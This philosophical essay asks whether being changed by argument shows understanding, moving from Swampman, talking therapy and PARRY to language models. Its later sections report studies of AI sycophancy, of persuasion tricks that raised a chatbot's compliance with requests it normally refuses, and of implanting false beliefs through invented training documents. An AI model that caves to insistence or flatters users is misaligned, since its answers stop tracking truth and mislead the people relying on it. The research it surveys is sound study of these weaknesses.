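Learning can't be sufficient for understanding, since a machine made of matchboxes can learn through reward and punishment without understanding anything. In the early 1960s the British computer scientist Donald Michie built such a machine, called MENACE, to play noughts and crosses. It had about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it could face, and each held coloured beads whose colours stood for moves. Michie shook the box for the current position and played the move matching the bead that came out. He punished a loss by removing the beads drawn in that game, and rewarded a win or a draw by adding more beads of the colours played. MENACE improved until it could compete with him.

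The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave learning a different role in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He asked how the *meaning* of a state inside a creature could affect what the creature does, when the state's physical properties seem enough to explain the behaviour. His answer is that learning can connect a state to an action because of what the state indicates. Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. Afterwards it avoids butterflies with the same pattern. Some state of its brain already indicated that pattern before the jay got sick, but the state now controls the jay's behaviour because of what it indicated. Dretske holds that the state has come to *represent* something and can therefore be wrong, as when the jay refuses a viceroy, a different butterfly that looks similar.

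A thermostat fails this condition. The metal strip inside it indicates the temperature, and an engineer connected it to the boiler for that reason, but the reason is the engineer's. Dretske says something similar about instincts, which natural selection wired up in an animal's ancestors. This lets him distinguish Bennett's amoeba from the jay. It also makes learning a constitutive criterion, part of what it is to have a meaningful state rather than just a sign of one. But the learning can be very basic, and the account doesn't obviously exclude a simple robot that learns from its mistakes. Dretske's condition is for having any beliefs at all, which requires much less than understanding a reason.

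Davidson's Swampman, from "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), is the hardest case for views like this. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing beside it. The strike destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, goes to his house and seems to write an article. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson says there is one. Swampman can't *recognise* the friends, because he has never met them, and he can't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson does not see how Swampman could be said to mean anything by his sounds, or to have any thoughts.

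Dretske accepts that conclusion. He compares Swampman to an accidental duplicate of his car. The duplicate's fuel gauge does not move as the tank empties, but Dretske says we would be wrong to call it broken, because nobody designed it to show fuel or anything else.

Davidson is persuasive that Swampman cannot recognize Davidson's friends, since who a thought is about often depends on whom the thinker has met, and Swampman has met nobody. It is much less clear that he fails to understand that seven and five make twelve, or that he should get out of the way of a car. If asked why, he gives the reason Davidson would have given, and if told that the bridge is closed, he takes another road. To deny that he understands any of this, we have to say that two men who are physically identical, and who do everything equally well, differ in understanding because of something that happened years ago to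 only one of them.

The example also separates having learned from being able to learn. On his first morning Swampman has learned nothing, but he can be taught as easily as any professor. By the end of a week he has met Davidson's friends, eaten in the house and been corrected about the date, so on Dretske's account his states must have started to acquire meanings. Yet he answers questions about the bridge on Friday exactly as he did on Monday, and it is hard to believe that he knows what he's talking about only on Friday.

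## Psychological curability: change through words

Psychological curability is a test of whether a creature understands. The argument is that if words can free a creature of a faulty belief, habit or disorder, the creature must have understood them, whereas a fault in a mechanism needs repair. For example, Swampman takes another road when he hears that the bridge is closed, and he would go back to the old one if he heard that it had reopened, without anyone adjusting his brain.

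### A man, a dog and a robot at a bridge

A man, a dog and a delivery robot will not cross a safe footbridge. The man has read that an inspector condemned it. A neighbour tells him that the report was about the bridge upstream, and he walks across. The dog once caught its paw in the bridge's metal grating. Its owner uses desensitisation, a use of conditioning, feeding it sausage fifty metres from the bridge and then a little closer each day. After two weeks the dog crosses. The robot's distance sensor is misaligned and registers the grating as a sheer drop, so a technician realigns it.

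All three end up on the far side, so only the way they got there can distinguish them. It isn't enough that the neighbour used a single sentence, because a sudden shout might also have sent the man running across. The change counts only if it depends on what the words mean. If the man speaks no Hungarian, the same sentence in Hungarian should leave him where he is. The change must also survive paraphrase, so "They condemned the other one" should work just as well. A dog that jumps up at "Walkies!" but ignores "Shall we go out?" may have learned only a sound.

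Reversing the message should reverse the change. If the neighbour had said that the inspector condemned both bridges, the man should not have crossed. Finally, the change should spread to whatever follows from the message. The man now lets his children use the footbridge and starts to avoid the one upstream, though nobody told him to. The dog's new confidence may also spread, but to things that look or smell like the grating, and nothing in its training would make it wary of a different bridge.

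Suppose instead that a woman who designed the bridge is terrified of crossing it. She has no false belief for the neighbour to correct, and she may need to approach it in small steps, as the dog did. If she had broken her leg, it would need repair. Curability depends on the particular fault, and people have many faults that words can't remove. We can therefore test only whether words can remove some of a creature's faults.

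### Whether an argument can be a cause

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre proposed something close to this test in 1957. He defined behaviour as rational if and only if somebody can influence or inhibit it by raising a logically relevant consideration. He argued that such behaviour cannot have the kind of causes that physiologists study, because if a new argument is both necessary and sufficient to change a man's mind, the state of his glands is not sufficient.

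Malcolm defended a related view with the example of a door. A man turns the knob and the door opens, but a hidden electric mechanism opened it at that moment. Since the knob had no effect, we can't say that he opened the door. Malcolm thought that a complete explanation of the man's hand movement in terms of nerves and muscles would likewise mean that his intention had no effect. If so, nobody would ever act because of a reason, and the neighbour's remark would have worked in the same way as the technician's screwdriver.

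Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, replies that presenting an argument is also a cause. It makes air waves, moves eardrums and has effects deep in the listener's brain. So even if causes fixed what a man did, we can't infer that nobody could have talked him out of it, because trying would have changed the causes. The comparison with the door fails because the door would have opened whatever the man did with the knob, whereas the man would have stayed on the bank if the neighbour had said nothing.

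Dennett therefore distinguishes between an input that has its effect as information and one that has its effect by a short circuit. If someone creeps up behind you and yells "Flinch, please!" in your ear, you will flinch, but you won't be complying with a request.

Students once suggested to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that talking therapy does nothing, while Prozac acts on the brain's chemistry. In *Re: Psychotherapy*, Harnad (1995) asked them to imagine someone who is miserable because nothing good ever happens to him. News that he has won the lottery lifts his mood at once, before he has spent any of the money, and by more than a normal dose of Prozac ever does. Harnad thinks both changes are physical, and they can be even though only the change caused by the news passes the test. The news would work in any language the man knows, and his mood would sink again if he learned that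 the ticket was last week's, whereas the drug's effect doesn't depend on what he believes about a ticket.

MacIntyre's definition leaves open how many considerations a creature must respond to. Strander, in *Tropism and Equivocation*, points out that Dennett's criticism works only if MacIntyre meant *any* relevant consideration, but MacIntyre wrote "some". No finite system could respond to every relevant consideration. But if responding to some is enough, almost any creature qualifies, since even the *Sphex* wasp responds to the fact that her cricket has moved. Dennett treats rationality as a matter of degree, and the test has to do the same. It gives stronger evidence of understanding when a wider variety of messages can change what a creature does.

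### What knowledge leaves unchanged

The closest concept to psychological curability in the scientific literature is Pylyshyn's *cognitive penetrability*. He coined the term in 1980 for processes that work differently depending on what the subject believes or wants. The change must also make sense given the content of those beliefs and desires. A stomach ache caused by worry about an exam doesn't qualify, because the pain doesn't follow rationally from anything the student believes about the exam.

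The standard example of an impenetrable process is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines are the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that open outwards. The second line looks longer, even after you have measured both and know that they are equal. Pylyshyn argued that the whole early stage of vision is like this. He thought that knowledge can direct your attention to one part of a picture without changing how vision processes it. Some psychologists disagree. In 2006 Thorsten Hansen and colleagues reported that people who adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey made it slightly blue, as if to cancel a yellow they expected to see.

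A process is penetrable if a belief can influence it, however the subject came by the belief. Curability by words requires two steps. The listener must accept the message, and the faulty process must respond to her new belief. The engineer who fears her own bridge accepts that it is safe, but her fear doesn't respond. This is evidence about her fear, but it isn't evidence against her understanding of bridges, just as seeing the illusion doesn't show that someone can't use a ruler.

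In a 2016 paper on implicit bias, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum used a similar idea to find out what kind of state a fault is. He argued that an association between two things, such as salt and pepper, changes only if a person stops encountering them together or encounters one of them paired with something opposed to it. Argument should have no direct effect on the association, so if argument does change a state, that state is not a mere association and probably has the structure of a belief.

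Many psychologists had thought that implicit bias was association. They measure it by how quickly people sort words and faces into categories, and they count a slower response when "Black" and "good" share a key as bias. Mandelbaum cited a 2009 study by Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and Michael McCaslin in which strong arguments for hiring more Black professors reduced this bias more than weak arguments did. Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson published a clearer case in 2015. People read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and took precious things, and they formed a bad impression of him on both direct and indirect measures. When they learned that the houses had been on fire and the precious things were children, their impression became favourable, even on the indirect measure.

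Association explains other results better. In 2006 Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji taught people to prefer one imaginary tribe to another, then told them that the tribes' characters were actually reversed. The participants changed what they said about the tribes, but their quick responses hardly changed. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine ways of reducing racial bias, using 6,321 participants. All nine worked at first, but none still had an effect hours or days later.

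The diagnostic is useful, but it gives a clear answer only when argument and pairing occur separately, and they often occur together. A good argument for hiring someone also pairs that person with good things in the listener's mind. A child who meets ten friendly dogs after one bad one is being conditioned, but she is also collecting evidence. The rescue story is strong evidence because equally good news about the man had less effect when it left the break-ins unexplained. People's response changed because of what the fire implied about the burglary.

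### Reasoning with people and managing them

We treat people differently depending on whether we think we can reason with them. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson described the difference in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), a lecture on free will. Ordinary relationships, he says, involve reactions such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness, which respond to the goodwill or ill will that others show us. If I learn that a man injured me unknowingly, I may stop resenting the injury, but I still treat him as someone I could resent. If I learn that he is only a child, or is deluded, I suspend such reactions altogether. I then take the *objective attitude* and see him as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson says I can fight, talk to and even negotiate with someone I see only in this way, but I cannot reason with him.

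Strawson treats curing as a form of management, so in his sense the neighbour corrects the man at the bridge but doesn't cure him. A weakness of the term "psychological curability" is that it covers both the engineer's gradual training and the man's change of mind. Strawson also describes a treatment that falls between the two. A psychoanalyst suspends her ordinary reactions to a patient so that nobody will need to suspend them later. She wants his behaviour to become understandable in terms of his conscious purposes.

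The attitude we take to somebody is poor evidence about him, though. Strawson notes that we sometimes look at a normal adult objectively, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of dealing with him. We also reason with small children before they can follow, as a kind of rehearsal. Bennett tried to explain exactly why the two attitudes exclude each other, but by his own account he failed. The test should depend on what happens when we reason with a creature, whatever our attitude to it.

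Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* lists six conditions for being a person. Persons are rational, they have states such as beliefs and desires, and others treat them as having such states. They can treat others the same way, which requires beliefs about others' beliefs. They can communicate in words, and they are conscious of themselves in some special way. The first three conditions depend on one another, and each later condition depends on the ones before it. The last two matter for responsibility because only someone who can give and take reasons can be argued into or out of anything. We shouldn't blame a creature that can't listen to reason about what it did.

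Dennett also thinks that people can persuade themselves. Harry Frankfurt had argued that a person, unlike an animal, can want to have different desires. For example, a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. If he reminds himself what smoking did to his father's lungs and promises himself a holiday, he is persuading himself as he would persuade a friend. A pill that removes the craving might work better, but by taking it he would not be appealing to his own reason.

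Persuasion needn't be honest. Dennett mentions a book on fake antiques that advises forgers to drill a hole through a table in some conspicuous place. The buyer thinks that nobody would make such an ugly hole without a purpose, so the table must have stood in somebody's home and must be genuine. The forger has *exploited* the buyer's reasoning, whereas a surgeon who rewired the buyer's brain to admire the table would have *tampered* with it. Only a creature that understands can be fooled by the hole, so successful deception of this kind is also evidence of understanding.

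To show how tampering would look from outside, Dennett imagines that a surgeon has implanted in Tom the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In one version, Tom mentions the brother at a party, can't answer when somebody asks his name, and gives up the belief when he realises that he is an only child. In another, he has a name and a full set of childhood memories ready, so the surgeon must have implanted a whole network of beliefs. In the last, he insists both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother. Dennett concludes that nobody can simply insert a belief, because a belief has to survive comparison with the rest of what a person thinks. That may be too strict, since people with delusions seem to believe things that fit badly with everything else they know. But his method is still a good way to test whether a conviction is a mere implant, which is to try to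 change it with evidence.

### What talking therapy changes

Talking therapy seems to be the best evidence that words can cure. In 2021, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues combined the results of 228 trials of psychotherapy for depression. About two months into the trials, symptom scores had fallen by at least half in 41% of patients who had therapy, compared with 17% of those who had usual care and 16% of those on a waiting list.

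These figures show that something in the treatment helps, but the test requires that the *message* does. In cognitive therapy, the therapist and patient examine beliefs such as "nobody likes me" and look for evidence against them. In 1996 Neil Jacobson and colleagues gave some of their 150 depressed patients the whole treatment, and others only the part that gets people to do more rewarding things. Both groups did equally well. In 2016 David Richards and colleagues published a British trial of 440 adults, which also found that this simpler treatment was no worse than full cognitive behavioural therapy. If a man feels better because he has started seeing his friends again, reward may have helped him more than argument did.

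Patients may also improve because they expect to. Those who take a dummy pill also see a doctor regularly and hope to recover. Cuijpers and colleagues found in 2014 that, across ten trials comparing psychotherapy with a dummy pill, the advantage of therapy was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. That would put the average therapy patient ahead of about 60% of those who took the pill.

There is some evidence that the content of the words matters. In 1999, Tony Tang and Robert DeRubeis noticed that many patients in cognitive therapy improved abruptly between one session and the next. Recordings showed that patients had changed their beliefs more in the session just before the improvement than in other sessions. This suggests that the change in beliefs helped, though patients whose mood is already lifting may find it easier to give up gloomy beliefs. The decisive experiment would give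 depressed patients the opposite message, that their bleakest thoughts are true, but no ethics committee would allow it.

Phobias are easier to treat, and direct experience plainly accounts for much of the improvement. In 1989 the Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst reported on twenty patients whom he had guided towards the thing they feared in a single session averaging about two hours. Four years later, 90% were much better or completely recovered. The study had no comparison group, but later trials confirmed that such exposure works. It resembles what the owner did with the dog, except that the owner had to lure the dog with sausage, while the patient agrees to approach the spider because she understands why it should help.

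In 2001 Öst and colleagues compared exposure with cognitive therapy for 46 people who feared enclosed spaces. About 80% improved substantially after exposure, and 79% after cognitive therapy, which addressed their beliefs about suffocating or being trapped. Only 18% of those on the waiting list did. The groups were small, but the result suggests that talking about what patients fear can relieve some phobias. Words and exposure may change the same expectation. A woman who stays in a lift for an hour learns that the air doesn't run out, and a therapist can give her good reason to believe this before she gets in.

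### Delusions and conspiracy theories

A delusion is a harder case because it seems by its nature to resist argument. In 1959 the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients at a hospital in Ypsilanti, Michigan, each of whom believed he was Jesus Christ. Rokeach hoped the contradiction would shake that belief. The patients met for two years, and all three kept their central belief. One said that the other two were not alive and that machines inside them did the talking.

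This patient evidently understood the objection, because he invented a reply to it. Two other living men claiming to be Christ counted against his own claim, so he denied that they were living. His reasoning was bad, but it responded to what the others' words meant. A misplaced thermometer also gives wrong readings, but it does not respond to a conflicting reading from a second thermometer. The patient fails the test if we require him to give up the delusion, but he does quite well if we look at how the objection affected the rest of what he said.

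Some people become less sure of their delusions through therapy. Sameer Jauhar and colleagues combined trials of cognitive therapy for schizophrenia in 2014 and found a small effect on symptoms overall. The effect was 0.62 standard deviations in trials where the assessors knew who had received therapy, and 0.15 where they did not. In 2021 Daniel Freeman and colleagues published a trial with 130 patients who had long believed that others meant to harm them. One group received a treatment designed for such fears, and the other received the same amount of friendly conversation. Conviction fell about eleven points more on a 100-point scale in the first group. Patients in that group also went into situations they feared and found out that they were safe, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of argument.

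The clearest evidence comes from people with ordinary false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it for three rounds with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to answer that particular evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. About a quarter of those who had believed the theory no longer did. Belief hardly changed in a control group that chatted with the model about something unrelated.

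The experiment comes close to meeting the conditions from the bridge. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell slightly, though the conversations had not been about them. When participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, the conversation did not reduce their belief in it. In a 2025 follow-up by the same researchers, the effect largely disappeared when the model was told to persuade people without using facts. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in a 2025 study of 955 participants that it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. So the effect depended more on the evidence than on the speaker's manner or reputation.

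In a study released in early 2026, Costello and colleagues had 2,724 people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. A version of the model without its usual safeguards was as good at raising belief as at lowering it. When the researchers then had the model correct what it had said, the new beliefs went away.

That is worrying, since it means people are poorly protected against falsehood, but the test predicts it, because people who understand an argument can be misled by it, as the buyer was by the hole in the table. The studies rely on what participants reported, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. That would not easily explain why facts mattered so much, or why the effect lasted two months. Most believers still believed to some extent afterwards, so even a well-aimed argument usually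 changes people's minds only partly.

### Hypnosis and placebo

Hypnosis changes people through words without giving them reasons. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. They are slow when the word "red" appears in blue, because they can't help reading it. In 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues told highly suggestible people under hypnosis that the words they would see later would look like meaningless symbols from a foreign language. When they did the task afterwards, the usual delay disappeared, but it remained in people who were hard to hypnotise.

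This passes most of the test because the effect depends on what the suggestion means, a paraphrase should produce it too, and a hypnotist can suggest the opposite. But the people had no reason to think that English words had turned into foreign symbols, and nobody gave them one. They also weren't wrong about anything, since they knew English before and after the suggestion.

A hypnotic suggestion works only on someone who grasps what it says, so responding to it does show understanding. Hypnosis is a false positive only for the stronger claim that the subject responds to reasons. To rule it out, we must also require that the change depend on how well the message is supported. A creature that gives in to every sentence it hears then fails the test, as does one that gives in to none. If the man at the bridge learns that his neighbour was joking, he should go back to avoiding the bridge. If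 the neighbour had said that the bridge was safe because it was Tuesday, the man should not have crossed.

Placebos work differently. In a 2010 study of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave some of the patients inert pills. They told these patients that the pills contained no medicine but that placebos had been shown to help through the mind's effects on the body. After three weeks, 59% of them reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who got no pills. What the doctor said about earlier results gave the patients some reason to expect relief, but any effect of that expectation on their bowels was not a response to reasons.

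Dennett's essay on mechanism distinguishes the two effects. A man's belief that a gun was loaded may cause a heart attack, and it may lead him to throw himself to the floor. The belief makes sense of the dive but not of the heart attack. Similarly, the doctor's words can change a patient's beliefs in a way that passes the test, but the further change in the gut does not pass it. Some placebo effects don't even need a message. In 1975 Robert Ader and Nicholas Cohen gave rats sweetened water together with a drug that suppresses the immune system. Later the sweetened water alone weakened the rats' immune response.

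### What the test can require

A person can understand an argument without being persuaded by it. Suppose the man at the bridge is so stubborn that he never admits a mistake. When the neighbour explains about the inspector, he says she has always been careless with newspapers. When she shows him the report, he says the council probably changed the name of the bridge. He has understood her each time, and each reply responds to what she has just said. If we tested only whether he crossed, we would miss this understanding.

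The same goes for creatures without language. Showing the chimpanzees at Ngamba that the food in the window was only a picture corrected their mistake much as a message would. Words make a better test because a speaker can paraphrase them, reverse them and talk about things that are not there, but an animal's inability to take such a test doesn't count as failing it.

Psychological curability is most defensible as sufficient evidence of understanding, not as a necessary condition for it. If a message removes a creature's fault because of what it means, whatever its wording, and the opposite message would have had the opposite effect, we have good evidence that the creature understood it. The evidence is much better if the change extends to what the message implies and disappears when support for the message is withdrawn. Even then, it shows only that the creature understood messages of that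 kind. The man may understand a remark about an inspector but not the engineer's explanation of the loads on the bridge.

If nothing anyone said or showed a man could affect his conviction, or even what he said in its defence, it would be hard to tell the conviction from a tic. Rokeach's patients were different, because they kept their delusions but had to keep finding new things to say about them. A stronger claim, that a belief must be curable, or open to correction, to count as a belief at all, is less plausible. Dennett comes close to it when he says that a belief must win its contests with the evidence.

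## Whether machines can be changed through words

The earliest conversational programs played the therapist and the patient in talk therapy. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the therapist, ELIZA, in 1966. It searched each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stored reply. A rule for "I am" followed by any words could turn "I am unhappy at my job" into "How long have you been unhappy at your job?" When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

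Weizenbaum named ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion*, because a teacher could keep improving its speech. The teacher did this by editing a script of rules. Telling ELIZA in conversation that it had misunderstood produced another scripted reply and left the rules unchanged. Conversations affected users more than they affected the program. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanism justifies is known as the *ELIZA effect* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*).

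### Colby's artificial patients

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, worked on simulating both the therapist and the patient. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed a program as therapist, an idea Weizenbaum came to detest. Colby had already simulated a patient, a woman who hated her father but could not admit it. The program stored her beliefs as sentences, looked for conflicts between them and disguised the ones that caused trouble, so that "I hate father" might become "Father hates me".

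Colby considered treating such programs. *Kenneth Colby*, a page from CASBS, the Stanford research centre where he had been a fellow, lists his 1964 paper "Experimental Treatment of Neurotic Computer Programs". But improvement in such a program is weak evidence that talk can cure a machine, because the programmer has decided beforehand how each kind of remark will affect each kind of belief.

His best-known patient was PARRY, which simulated a paranoid man. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, gave him a life story. He was a single post-office clerk of 28 who had attacked a bookmaker over an unpaid bet and now thought the Mafia was after him. The program searched everything the interviewer typed for signs of ill will, and it kept three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale from 0 to 20. Threats raised fear and insults raised anger, according to the formula

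new level = old level + *r* × (20 − old level)

where *r* depended on the remark. If an insult has an *r* of 0.4, it takes anger from 0 to 8, and a second one takes it from 8 to 12.8. Mistrust rises too, by half that fraction of the remaining distance, so the first insult takes it from 0 to 4.

Anger then falls by 1 with each inoffensive exchange and is gone after eight. Mistrust falls by only 0.05 each time, and it cannot return to zero because each rise in fear or anger also raises the lowest level mistrust can reach. Here the new minimum is 0.8, which mistrust reaches after 64 inoffensive exchanges. As Colby and colleagues pointed out, any fear or anger that an interviewer causes can only leave the model more distrustful by the end.

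The numbers affected which reply PARRY selected from its lists. High anger produced hostile replies, and high fear produced suspicious questions or ended the interview. Arguing with PARRY raised the numbers. When an interviewer asked whether it was sure about the Mafia, it replied "You don't believe me?" and all three rose. The interviewer answered that he was doing his best, and PARRY responded with silence. Even a compliment raised its anger if mistrust was already high.

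### What psychiatrists made of PARRY

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without telling them that one was a program. They then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, explained that one patient was a computer model and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 right out of 67.

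These are the results one would expect from guessing, but the judges only read transcripts and could not ask their own questions. Colby and Hilf conceded that the 1971 model would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could interview it themselves. Paranoia was also a convenient illness to simulate, because when PARRY could not interpret a sentence, it often went on with its story about gangsters, and this looked like the rigidity of a paranoid patient.

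Some critics thought PARRY seemed paranoid only because its stored replies sounded paranoid in any order. Colby answered them in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974) with an experiment in which psychiatrists rated thought disorder from 0 to 9. Patients averaged 2.99, PARRY 3.78 and a version that picked its replies at random 5.94, so the rules for choosing replies made some difference. However, on a separate scale for understanding language, a newer PARRY scored 5.48 and patients scored 7.42.

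Colby came close to the idea of psychological curability in the same paper, though he was writing about people. If a disorder lies in the "hardware" of the brain, he wrote, symbols may do little against it, but if it lies in strategies a person has learned, it is worth trying to reprogram them with words and meanings. His theory was that paranoid thinking wards off humiliation, so he expected patients to improve if therapists made them less sensitive to it. Colby, Faught and Parkison (1979), in *Cognitive therapy of paranoid conditions*, used the model to suggest ways of treating human patients.

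PARRY could not have got better through talk. Its rules let an interviewer raise or lower three numbers but not remove a delusion, and every new interview began from the same settings. In 1972 researchers connected it to a version of ELIZA's therapist over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and PARRY complained about bookies. The patient in Ypsilanti at least revised his story to meet an objection, when he decided that his rivals were dead men operated by machines, but PARRY's story stayed the same however the interviewer objected.

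### Four ways to change a language model

A language model can produce replies that were not stored in advance, and it can be changed in several ways. Suppose a library's chatbot gives visitors a closing time of six, but the library now closes at eight.

**Correction in conversation.** When a visitor tells a library's chatbot that the hours changed last week, it gives the new hours for the rest of the conversation. This resembles persuasion, since the visitor supplies a reason and the answers change to fit it. But the chatbot's weights haven't changed, so it gives the next visitor the old hours, whereas a librarian she had corrected would give the new ones.

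**Standing instructions.** The library adds a line about the new hours to the system prompt, the text that the software places before every conversation. This is more like teaching, or briefing a new employee, except that the chatbot needs the line every time, as Henry Molaison would have, even though an employee could learn the hours and stop needing the memo. A few words in the system prompt can have a wide effect. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler. The company blamed an update that had added instructions, such as one not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and it removed them. None of the instructions it published mentioned Hitler.

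Suppose engineers train the model further on notices that give the new closing time. This training resembles conditioning because it makes many tiny adjustments to the weights without presenting the model with any argument. The resemblance is closer if they instead reward right answers and penalise wrong ones. But the comparison fails because a dog that gets sausage near a bridge learns only about bridges and sausages, while a model can be trained on text about anything, including why a rule exists.

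**Direct alteration of inner activity.** Engineers find a pattern of activity inside the network that goes with some topic or trait, and strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. In May 2024 Anthropic did this to Claude 3 Sonnet with a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model began to bring the bridge into unrelated answers and, at a high setting, described itself as the bridge. Like surgery, this changes the model without giving it reasons, but engineers can undo it by restoring the original setting.

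Words can guide even direct changes to a model's inner activity. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, describes a method that starts with a plain description of a trait such as sycophancy. A program uses the description to write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and the researchers subtract the model's average inner activity under the discouraging instructions from its average under the encouraging ones. Adding the difference to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Finding the difference depends on the model's response to the meaning of the instructions, but adding or subtracting it would work the same way whatever the model had been told.

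### Arguments and insistence

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of truth. It matters for the test because the man at the bridge should change his mind when his neighbour gives him good grounds, not merely because she repeats herself. Early chatbots did badly at this. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

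In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then argued for the right answer when a model had been wrong and for a wrong answer when it had been right. The objections ranged from a simple contradiction to an argument with a citation. Models changed from wrong to right in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

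These percentages depend partly on how often each model was wrong to begin with, because only a wrong answer can change to a right one, so they don't by themselves show a preference for truth. Objections with citations caused the most changes from right to wrong, even though the citations supported a falsehood. Once a model had given in to the user, it stuck to the user's view under further pressure 78.5% of the time.

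A person who doesn't know the answer may reasonably defer to what seems to be a published study, just as the buyer of the antique table reasoned well from a faked hole. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi, 2025) describes behavior that is harder to excuse. Models were more likely to endorse an answer when it came as a user's reply to them than when it appeared side by side with the conflicting answer for judgment. The arguments were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the situation.

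Kim and Khashabi also found that models gave in more often to an objection with detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual disagreement swayed them more than a formal critique did. So the models responded to reasons, or at least to what looked like reasons, but also to tone, which should make no difference.

In another 2025 study, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models choose between two answers to a question about a city's latitude, then gave them advice from another model along with a figure for that adviser's accuracy. The models could see their first answers in some trials but not in others. They changed their answers less often when they could see them. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. An ideal reasoner would do neither, because seeing an answer does not make it more likely to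 be correct, and an adviser of a given accuracy is equally reliable whether it agrees or disagrees.

Models can also change what they do in response to words that give no relevant reason. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it is supposed to refuse. Across 28,000 conversations, it complied with 33% of plain requests and 72% of those that used a standard persuasion trick, such as claiming that a famous AI expert had approved the request or first getting the model to agree to something milder.

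People also fall for these tricks, which the psychologist Cialdini identified by studying human persuasion. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people asked to match the lengths of lines agreed with a group's obvious error about a third of the time. Nobody concluded from this that they could not understand a remark about a line. Models fail the test outright only if it makes no difference to them whether a claim is supported, and the evidence suggests that it makes some difference. All the models in these experiments are now old. Newer ones may hold out better against mere insistence, but that is not enough, because a model trained never to back down would be as hard to correct as PARRY.

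### Whether a revision spreads

The man who learns that the inspector condemned the other bridge starts to avoid that one too. To see whether models do anything similar, researchers have to check answers other than the one they corrected.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Jiayi Geng, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues tested whether models' beliefs change as they talk and read. After ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7%. Grok 4's stated views on political questions shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which their choice of tool would reveal a view without their being asked about it. These choices shifted in line with the stated beliefs, so the conversations and texts changed what the models did as well as what they said.

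That result shows that a change made through conversation can affect behavior. But nobody had set out to correct an error, and ten rounds of talk seem a poor reason to change so much. We would consider a person suggestible if their views shifted that far in an afternoon.

*Believe It or Not* (2025), by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, compares three ways to implant a false belief in a model: stating it in the prompt, editing the weights that seem to store the relevant fact, and training the model on many invented documents that treat the falsehood as true. The researchers tested whether the belief affected the model's estimates on questions several steps removed from it, and whether it survived when the model reviewed its own answer or someone challenged it. Training on documents often produced a belief that passed both tests, but prompting and editing weights did not.

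Dennett anticipated these results in his story of a surgeon who makes Tom believe he has a brother in Cleveland. Editing a few weights resembles the surgery that leaves Tom unable to name the brother, and training on a large set of documents resembles the surgery that also gives him childhood memories. As Dennett would also expect, falsehoods that contradicted basic facts about the world were brittle even after training on documents.

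Words in a prompt produced the shallowest change, although they are the closest thing to telling somebody something. But failing to hold on to a claim counts against the model only when the claim was well supported. These claims were false, and the model's training contained a great deal of evidence against many of them. A cook would behave just as sensibly if she went along with a stranger's claim that cakes bake best at a temperature that would burn them, then dropped it when someone asked whether she was sure.

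### Training on reasons

Several experiments suggest that an explanation in the training text changes what a model learns from the examples, and is not just more text to imitate. If so, training is not all conditioning, even though it updates the weights by the same procedure whatever the text is about.

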